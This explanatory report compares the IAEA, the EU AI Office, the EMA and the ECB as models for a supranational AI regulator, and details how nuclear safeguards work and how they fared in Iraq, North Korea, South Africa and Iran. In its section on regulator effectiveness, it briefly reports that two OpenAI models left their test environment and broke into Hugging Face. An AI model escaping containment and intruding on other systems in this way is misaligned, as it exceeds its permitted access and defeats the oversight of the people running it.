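# Designing a supranational AI regulator: what the IAEA, the EU AI Office and the EU's medicines and banking authorities show

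## What is a supranational regulator?

A supranational regulator is a public body with authority across several states, whose decisions directly bind firms or the states themselves without needing each state's consent every time. The European Central Bank (ECB) is an example. It has supervised the largest banks in the euro area since November 2014 and, according to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions*, grants and withdraws the licence of every bank in the participating countries. A government cannot veto the withdrawal of a failing bank's licence, even if it wants to keep the bank open.

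The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and some of the products themselves. There is no such regulator for the whole world, but in 2026 Finland, Norway and 20 other countries, with the EU's backing, called for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

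An intergovernmental body, through which states cooperate, is weaker than a supranational regulator because its powers over each state depend on what that state has agreed to. The best-known example in technology is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, the Agency applies safeguards (declarations, measurements and inspections to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons) to projects it assists and, when the states concerned request it, to other nuclear activities. States without nuclear weapons that signed a second treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, thereby accepted a duty to let the Agency verify that their nuclear work is peaceful.

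The IAEA and the EU differ in degree, according to how much a state accepts when it consents to join. Both began with states signing treaties. The IAEA's Board of Governors decides most questions by majority vote and can find a state in breach against that state's will. But an IAEA member accepts a defined set of checks, while an EU member that has accepted the treaties is bound by thousands of later decisions, including ones it voted against.

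The IAEA has never been an EU agency, though people often take it for one, perhaps because of its name and its seat in Vienna. Its Statute opened for signature on 26 October 1956, five months before six states signed the Treaty of Rome, from which the EU grew. In its agreement with the IAEA, the United Nations recognised it as an "autonomous international organization" of "inter-governmental character", working under the UN's aegis.

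The term "EU agency" is narrower. It means a body with its own legal personality that EU law sets up outside the Commission for a defined task. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is an EU agency. The ECB is not, because the EU treaties make it one of the Union's institutions, alongside the Parliament and the Commission. The AI Office is not an agency either. In the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

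### Five jobs

Regulators write rules, license firms or products, monitor them afterwards, investigate suspected breaches and punish violations, though few do all five. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives a comparable list for a future international AI body, which could set standards, help others apply them, monitor compliance through audits and licences, and control inputs such as computing power. The list omits punishment, a power that the IAEA and the EMA also largely lack.

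The EMA's scientific committees evaluate a medicine and recommend a decision, but the Commission or a national authority gives the legal approval, according to EMA's *What we do*. The ECB, by contrast, can make legal decisions itself. The European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) empowers it to request information, inspect banks on site, authorise them and penalise them. The ECB can also issue regulations, which ECB (2019) describes as general in scope and directly applicable in the euro-area states, but it must do so within banking law made by the EU's legislators.

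The AI Office is the newest enforcer of the four. Its powers over providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

| Job | IAEA | EMA | ECB | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write rules | In part: its safety standards bind its own operations, those it assists and those for which states request them | No laws, only scientific guidelines | Yes, within EU banking law | In part: the Commission can amend technical thresholds in the AI Act |
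| License | No, though it approves the design of facilities under its safeguards | No: it advises, and the Commission or a national authority decides | Yes, for every bank in the participating countries | No: providers of the most advanced models only have to notify the Commission |
| Monitor | Yes, where a state has accepted safeguards | Yes, it follows the safety of medicines after approval | Yes, directly for more than 100 large banks and indirectly for about 2,000 smaller ones | Yes, for general-purpose models and some AI systems |
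| Investigate | Yes, with its own inspectors, within its agreements with states | In part: it coordinates inspections | Yes, including on site | Yes, it can demand documents and test models |
| Punish | No fines: it can cut off assistance, suspend membership rights and report a state to the UN Security Council | No, but it can ask the Commission to fine a company | Yes, by penalties and loss of licence | Yes, by fines on model providers |

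Only the ECB does all five. The AI Office does all but licensing. A company can release a model in Europe without the Office's permission, so the Office mostly acts on models that people are already using.

### Models, systems and systemic risk

The AI Office's supervisory powers depend on a distinction between a model and a system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, contains the definitions now in force. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence the world around it.

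In practice, the system is the product a person uses, and the model is the component that does most of the processing. Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that ranks job applications, built on a language model from a Californian laboratory. The laboratory is the model's provider, the company is the system's provider, and the EU AI Act calls the employer who buys the software a deployer. The Act gives each of them different duties. Many other companies may be building on the same model, for uses such as tutoring or credit scoring.

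The Act therefore regulates AI systems according to their use and general-purpose models according to their capability. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a class of high-risk uses that includes CV-sorting software and exam scoring. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks.

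The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers that come specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and that significantly affect the EU market. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms make with it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model. In banking, by contrast, "systemic risk" usually refers to one failure that sets off others.

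A relative standard is hard to apply on the day a model comes out, so the legislators added a numerical threshold. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A processor performing a million billion of these steps per second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand running together would take less than twelve days.

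Compute is only a proxy for capability. A model below the threshold can still fall into the class if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. When the Commission explained the threshold, it estimated that training a model above it cost tens of millions of euros and observed that only a handful of companies made such models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, although it has the power and the duty to revise the threshold when the state of the art requires it.

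### Why regulate above the state?

The most familiar reason for a supranational regulator is that harm can cross borders. Ho and colleagues point to models that help malicious actors write attack code or design dangerous chemicals for use anywhere in the world. They argue that national regulation may fail even within the state that adopts it, since people there can get products made abroad and will suffer from accidents that begin there. The ECB justifies its own role similarly, saying that financial crises showed how quickly problems in one country's banks spread to another's.

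A few firms also serve the whole world with more or less the same models. If every EU member state examined these models itself, 27 teams would repeat the same job, and there are not enough specialists for that. The EU's own evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Divided among 27 national authorities, that would be little more than one person each.

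In a single market, a firm can also settle where supervision is mildest and sell everywhere, and a government that wants the jobs has a motive to keep supervision mild. Lawyers call the firm's choice regulatory arbitrage. The EU's legislators included preventing it, and treating banks equally, in the first article of the 2013 regulation on bank supervision, which EU Monitor reproduces. Ho and colleagues see the same pressure in AI, where opponents of regulation already cite national competitiveness.

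These arguments do not all call for a regulator covering the same countries. An EU regulator can stop firms from playing France off against Ireland, but not Europe off against the United States. The AI Act applies to providers based anywhere if they place a model or system on the EU market. It does not cover a dangerous model that its maker keeps off that market, and it exempts research, testing and development before release. The EU is too small to regulate what happens inside a laboratory before anything goes on sale, and so is any other group of states that leaves out the countries where the laboratories are.

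The objections are just as practical. A central regulator has less local knowledge than a national supervisor, which knows the local language and courts and has often dealt with the firm for years. Designers of European bodies have therefore kept national authorities involved. National authorities still approve most medicines and all clinical trials in the EU, and the ECB supervises each large bank through a joint team that includes national staff.

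Central bodies are also slow, and the AI Act is a good example. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for the technical standards that makers of high-risk systems would need. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026. The delay was one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI inside products such as machinery, to August 2028.

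Member states can also be slow, so it is not clear that leaving the work to them would have made it faster. They had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for AI supervision. By March 2026, eight of the 27 had done so, as 高 reported from a European Parliament briefing.

The objection from error seems harder to answer. If a single regulator sets the wrong threshold, as the EU may have done with 10^25 FLOP, the mistake applies in every member state at once, and no member state has a different threshold to compare it with. Some of 27 national regulators would also choose badly, but the results in other countries would reveal their mistakes.

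Finally, voters lose some control. People who dislike their national regulator can elect a government that changes its mandate, but to change a supranational regulator's mandate they also have to persuade voters in other countries. The ECB answers to the European Parliament and the Council, reports to national parliaments, and is subject to the EU's auditors and judges. These are real checks, but most citizens could not name the official who would be held responsible for the ECB's failures.

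How much weight each side deserves depends on what is being regulated. Local knowledge matters little for a frontier model, which is identical in every country and takes rare skills to understand, but it matters a great deal for software that ranks job applicants under national employment law.

### When is a regulator effective?

A regulator is effective if it detects breaches, changes what firms or states do, treats similar cases alike, and does this at an acceptable cost and speed. Its formal powers are a poor guide to whether it will achieve these results.

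Detection is difficult for outsiders to judge, because few recorded violations can mean either that companies comply or that the regulator misses violations. In 2007 the Commission adopted a procedure for fining drug companies up to 5% of their annual EU turnover at the EMA's request. Covington's *The new EU rules on financial penalties for pharma companies* (2019), a law firm's note, records only one known infringement procedure in the years that followed, which could have either explanation. A better sign is how a regulator learns of problems. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had steered the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post.

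A regulator's main purpose is to change how firms behave. This is also the hardest thing to prove, because it requires guessing what a firm would have done without the regulator. The best evidence comes from comparing firms before and after supervision begins, or comparing similar firms under different supervisors. Consistency is easier to measure. For example, two banks with the same balance sheet should face the same demands in Athens and Amsterdam. But consistency is worth little on its own, because a regulator can make the same mistake in every case.

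Both the regulator and the firms it regulates bear the cost of regulation. The EU's legislators conceded in the omnibus that delays in preparing standards and establishing national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". How fast a regulator needs to work depends on how quickly the product changes. A medicine stays the same molecule for decades, so a year-long review delays its benefits but still yields a useful answer. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a year-long review may assess a model that its maker has already withdrawn.

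## How does the IAEA check what states declare?

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to give some of their uranium to an international body, which would store it and share it out for peaceful uses. The IAEA Statute of 1956 kept much of that plan. Members can deposit nuclear material with the Agency, which can pass it on to others and send inspectors to check how they use it. The Agency became best known for its inspections. It never handled much nuclear material, because countries that wanted reactors and fuel mostly bought them directly from the United States, the Soviet Union and other suppliers.

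Every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year, admits new members and approves the budget. The 35-member Board of Governors does most of the governing. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 Board members for their advanced nuclear technology, including at least one from every region, and the General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Countries with large nuclear industries can therefore stay on the Board indefinitely. The Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, heads the staff for a four-year term and answers to the Board. Neither he nor his inspectors may take instructions from a government.

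### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty added

In the 1960s the Agency safeguarded individual items. A state that accepted inspection of an imported reactor also had to account for the plutonium it made there, but it could build a second reactor nearby without opening it to inspection. A later IAEA comparison of safeguards agreements called this approach "facility oriented". India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind, because they never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

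Under the treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal is still legally disputed.

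Only the non-nuclear states in this bargain have to accept inspection. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this during the negotiations in 1967, according to the US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. The United States responded by offering to open some of its own plants to inspectors. All five nuclear powers have since volunteered facilities outside their military programmes, but they choose which ones, as Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) explains. The resentment persists, and in 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without a final document for the third time in a row. Members were divided over disarmament as well as safeguards, according to CAPSS's *Nuclear Tracker* (2026), a bulletin from an Indian defence institute.

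### Safeguards step by step

A non-nuclear state that joins the treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever it came from. The model text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

The IAEA starts by checking the accounts that each state must keep of its nuclear material. The state's national accounting system divides its nuclear plants into "material balance areas", such as a fuel store or one part of a factory, and records everything that enters, leaves or stays in each. The IAEA must avoid duplicating this work. Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched (which raises its share of the fissile isotope uranium-235), so ore in a mine is exempt.

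Next, the state must declare all the material under safeguards in a first report to the Agency, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it reports changes in its stocks month by month. If it has reason to think that more than an agreed amount has gone missing, it must report that without delay.

The state also gives the Agency the design of each facility, as early as possible before nuclear material arrives there. Agency staff use the design to decide where to take measurements and install equipment, and inspectors can visit the building to see whether it matches the drawings. If a drawing is especially sensitive, the state can insist that the Agency study it on the state's premises without taking a copy.

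Operators then measure what they hold, usually once a year. They take the opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and the closing stock. Inspectors call the remainder "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because every measurement contains some error. To avoid relying on the operator's figures, inspectors make their own measurements, check the plant's instruments and take duplicate samples for analysis.

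The Agency relies on seals and cameras between visits. An intact seal on a container of plutonium is evidence that nobody has opened it, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. In 2025 the Agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

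Inspections come with many restrictions. On a routine visit, inspectors can look at the records but can enter only the "strategic points" that the state and the Agency have agreed in advance. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that process plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's at most other places, though the Agency can make some visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany the rest.

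The model agreement limits even the amount of routine inspection. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that processes plutonium, the maximum is 30 times the square root of the number of kilograms it handles a year, so a plant handling 8,000 kg could receive about 2,700 inspector-days, the equivalent of nine inspectors working full time. The agreement's negotiators included such limits to protect commercial secrets and keep inspectors from disrupting the industry.

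Within these limits, the Agency decides how much attention each state needs. As the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains, staff list the routes by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb, such as misusing a declared plant or building a secret one, and estimate how long each would take. They give the most scrutiny to routes that a state could complete within two years or that involve the most sensitive materials. By June 2025 the Agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them.

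Finally, the Agency draws a conclusion about each state every year. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, it concludes only that the material the state declared stayed in peaceful use. In 2025 it could not draw even this conclusion for 13 states. They have an old form of the "small quantities protocol", an arrangement for countries with very little nuclear material. The old form suspends the state's duty to submit a first report and the Agency's right to verify anything there.

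The agreements also let a state take material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. The state must tell the Agency how much material is involved, but the Agency has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it. Inspectors then cannot check directly that the fuel is where the state says it is. The Agency is still discussing the arrangements with states that plan nuclear-powered vessels, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

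### What the Additional Protocol adds

Inspectors who check a state's declarations may miss whatever it leaves out. Iraq hid a weapons programme this way until 1991. In 1997 the Board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and workshops that make parts for enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of secret work.

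With that access the Agency can try to reach what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, is in peaceful use. A state does not receive this conclusion automatically by signing. According to the European Union's statement, 75 states had it for 2025, the same number the IAEA had reported for 2024, and the Agency was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force. The conclusion is a judgement based on the available evidence, since nobody can search an entire country. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, notes that the Agency's own head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol could not ensure the discovery of every secret activity.

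The treaty does not oblige states to accept the protocol. In June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force. Many of the other 47 are small countries with little nuclear material, but some are not. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria do not appear in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), a list of approved and signed protocols at the end of that year. Algeria, Belarus, Iran, Malaysia and Tunisia had signed protocols but not brought them into force.

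A state can give inspectors a good deal of access and still leave undeclared sites unchecked, as a planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia shows. In November 2026 Grossi called its inspection terms "very satisfactory", although they do not include the protocol (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). The terms allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Short notice makes it harder to tidy up a declared plant before inspectors arrive, but it does not help them check for plants the state has not declared.

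### How much is enough for a bomb?

The aim of a comprehensive agreement is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the Agency cannot rule out that someone could make one bomb. The time allowed for detecting its loss depends on how much work it would still take to turn the material into a bomb. Lyman gives the goals as follows.

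| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Either material in irradiated form, such as the plutonium in spent reactor fuel | As above | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

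The Agency can allow more time where it has reached the broader conclusion, because a state would then need both diverted material and a secret plant to process it.

Some critics think the quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, published by NPEC, an American non-proliferation institute, reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. They suggest that a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, needs 6 kg of plutonium if its designers have little technical skill and 3 kg if they have a lot. The official 8 kg includes an allowance for material lost in manufacture, so the figures are not quite comparable. Still, a skilled state might get two small bombs from one significant quantity. Halving the official figure would make the Agency's task harder, and accounting alone already cannot meet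 the present goal at large plants.

### Why accounting is not enough

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%. The uncertainty (standard deviation) in its annual balance is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody takes any plutonium, the annual balance will often be off by enough to make several bombs.

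Inspectors therefore need a threshold below which they treat a shortfall as ordinary error. If they are willing to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the threshold is 1.65 × 80 kg, or 132 kg. But a real loss of exactly 132 kg would trip the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss has to be larger by another 1.65 standard deviations:

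(1.65 + 1.65) × 80 kg = 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. If somebody took 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nobody had taken anything.

*Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the classic version of this calculation. According to Lyman, Miller's figure for the plant that Japan planned at Rokkasho was 246 kg. The Agency had acknowledged the problem and for a time used a looser target based on what a plant's instruments could detect, but it later dropped that target. Lyman observes that dropping it could look like a tightening of standards, but could also be a way of hiding how poorly the accounting performed.

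More frequent balances make smaller losses detectable. If the same plant calculated a balance every month with the same 1% error, each balance would cover about 667 kg and have an uncertainty of 6.7 kg. The detectable loss would fall to 22 kg, a little under three significant quantities. An annual balance also cannot meet a goal of detecting losses within one month, however accurate it is.

Monthly balances are much better at catching a sudden theft than a slow one. Someone who removed 0.7 kg a month would have enough for a bomb within a year while staying far below the threshold each month. Adding up the twelve balances helps only if their errors are random and partly cancel out. If an instrument always reads slightly low, the errors accumulate. An analysis on file at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that plants handling up to about 1,500 kg of plutonium a year could meet the goals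 for detecting sudden diversion, but needed special design features to meet those for slow diversion. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg would need further capabilities.

Seals and cameras are useful here because they work without measuring plutonium to within a fraction of a percent. Plutonium sits behind heavy shielding with few openings, and a camera or radiation detector at an opening may detect the removal of 8 kg, an amount too small to show up in the annual balance. But a camera cannot measure how much plutonium is in a tank, so the Agency needs material accounting as well. How well the two methods work together is disputed. In the same year as Miller's paper, J. E. Lovett argued in an American Physical Society newsletter (1990) that safeguards for reprocessing can be effective.

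The practical difficulties can be greater than a 1% error suggests. At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the residue in place, but the uncertainty of around 15% was too large to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The Agency wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work chambers and recover the powder. The operator refused until a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public. By Lyman's account, the operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment and announced in November 1996 that the discrepancy was below 10 kg. The accounts had revealed the discrepancy, but explaining it took publicity and more than two further years. The Agency's detection goal was one month.

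### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under the Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that there was a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the breach to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

Under the model agreement, the Board can refer a state to the Security Council if the Agency is unable to verify that no material has been diverted, even without proof that material is missing or that the state is building a bomb. Without this rule, a state could block a referral by keeping inspectors out. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but the state cannot take such a finding to arbitration, unlike most other disputes under the agreement.

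The Agency can end its assistance and ask for the return of material it has supplied, but these measures matter mainly to states that want its help. The General Conference can suspend a persistent offender by a two-thirds vote.

The Agency cannot fine a state or force its way into a building. If routine inspections leave doubts, it can ask for a special inspection, but it must first consult the state and needs its agreement to visit additional places. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the access "essential and urgent" and demand that the state grant it at once, but inspectors still cannot enter unless the state lets them in. Only the Security Council can go further, by imposing sanctions or authorising force, and each of the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers has a veto there.

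The current dispute with Iran has reached that point. The Agency could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium in 2025, according to the European Union's statement. In June 2026 Grossi sent his next report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), to the Board and the Security Council at the same time. In November Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

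### Safety standards are mostly advice

The Agency has much less authority over whether a reactor is safe than over whether its fuel goes into a bomb. Its safety standards are only advice unless a state requests them or the Agency is assisting the project, though many governments copy them into national law. The national regulator then decides whether a plant meets them and, unlike the Agency, can close a plant that does not.

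For safety, the Agency relies on peer review instead of compulsory inspection. A government can invite it to send a team of foreign experts to review a power station or the national regulator, but is free to ignore the team's recommendations. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, governments also report to one another on their safety work and answer questions about it. A regulator that wants to improve can learn a lot this way, but a government that suspects its plants would embarrass it may not invite a team.

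Nuclear accidents can harm other countries, as when fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe in 1986. But governments have their own reasons to prevent accidents, since their own citizens live nearest to the plants, and many prefer to trust a national regulator that knows those plants well. A government's assurance that it is not secretly building a bomb is worth much less to its neighbours, who have reason to want an outsider to check. This probably explains the difference.

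## How well has nuclear inspection worked?

Nuclear inspection can fail in three ways: inspectors may miss a secret weapons programme, a government may start one even though inspectors are likely to find it, or inspectors may find one and other governments may do nothing. People who argue about whether the IAEA "works" often confuse these failures, so they blame inspectors for a deadlock in the Security Council, or treat correct nuclear material accounts as proof that a country has no weapons programme.

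### Iraq hid its work beside the inspected buildings

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. They reported no significant diversion of nuclear material. In November 1991, a British minister conceded in Parliament that Iraq had nevertheless got round the safeguards in trying to develop a bomb (Hansard, 1991).

Much of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that inspectors already knew. Escorts took them to only two or three facilities there. A practitioner recalls in an interview recorded for PNNL, an American national laboratory, that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built against air attack, hid the rest. The Washington Institute, a think tank, quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the Agency's team in Iraq after the war, on his surprise at finding a "new R&D area" that inspectors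 had never entered. Iraq had done most of its secret development there.

*Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022), an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, reports that Iraq had built a second, undeclared fuel cycle close to the declared one. The inspectors' accounts of the declared material may well have been accurate, but they did not cover the second fuel cycle.

Accounts differ on whether the inspectors lacked powers or failed to use them. The IAEA has argued that Iraq could not have hidden most of this work if inspectors had held the Additional Protocol's rights in 1991. That is plausible for undeclared buildings on a declared site. But the Agency could already have requested a special inspection under Iraq's existing agreement and did not. Pursuit puts more of the blame on habit, a "that's the way we do things around here" attitude among safeguards staff.

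After the war the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, but Iraq still tried to hide equipment from them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recounts how a team traced Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment equipment to military camps, where guards turned the inspectors away several times. Once, inspectors photographed a convoy leaving by the back entrance while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The inspectors eventually accounted for most of the equipment, but they had the backing of governments that had just defeated Iraq, and few inspectors can count on such support.

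Twelve years later inspectors reached the right answer, but it did not prevent an invasion. In March 2003 the Agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American search teams afterwards confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

### North Korea: caught within a year

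North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took swabs at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant to check this. As plutonium ages, one of its isotopes decays into americium, so a laboratory can estimate when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several operations over several years. The plutonium North Korea presented also did not match the waste supposedly produced in the same operation.

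American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 the Agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. The Council asked the country to reconsider leaving but imposed no sanctions.

Within a year of starting work, the inspectors had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, but without access to the waste they could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or enough for a bomb. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and tested its first bomb in 2006. Better detection would probably not have changed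 the outcome, because the governments that received the inspectors' finding could not agree on how to force North Korea to comply and feared a war if they tried.

### South Africa wanted inspectors to believe it

South Africa built its bombs before it joined the treaty, so the Agency had no right to inspect the plant that enriched the uranium for them. Kelley (2023), who took part in the later inspections, writes that the programme produced seven nuclear explosive devices in the 1980s and that South Africa had secretly dismantled them by 1991. The country joined the treaty that year, but its government did not admit to the weapons until 1993, more than a year after inspectors had begun checking its nuclear material.

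To check whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium, the inspectors had to work out from old operating records how much a closed plant should have produced. Small errors in years of records could add up to enough uranium for a bomb. The government opened every site associated with the programme and made former staff available, and the Agency found no sign that the government had withheld anything.

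In South Africa, often cited as a model for disarmament, the government had already decided to give up the bomb and needed outsiders to believe it. Inspectors can confirm such a decision more easily than they can expose a government that wants to deceive them.

### Iran from 2002 to 2026

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Iran acknowledged in February 2003 that it was building two enrichment plants there. The IAEA needed a tip-off to learn of the site, but its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) shows that its inspectors then uncovered a good deal by themselves.

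Iran had said that 1.9 kg of missing imported uranium gas had leaked through faulty valves, but in October 2003 it admitted using the gas to test centrifuges. It had also denied making a certain uranium compound until the Agency found it in waste samples. Swabs from a workshop in Tehran contained particles of highly enriched uranium, but this did not establish who had enriched it. Iran blamed contaminated parts from abroad, an explanation the Agency later found broadly plausible for most of the particles.

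The Agency's access in Iran varied over the following years. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and removed the Agency's additional monitoring equipment in June 2022. As a result, the Agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and it considers that gap in its knowledge impossible to repair (IAEA, 2025).

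Inspectors nevertheless kept a close watch on the declared uranium. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, they estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, and they had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has made uranium enriched to this level.

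On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks wrecked Iran's known working enrichment plants, but they also meant the Agency no longer knew where the uranium was. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors were due there on 13 June but have never seen it. They do not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

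In September 2025 Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Israel National News, citing an Agency document, reported that by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction. Since the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, the Agency has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September.

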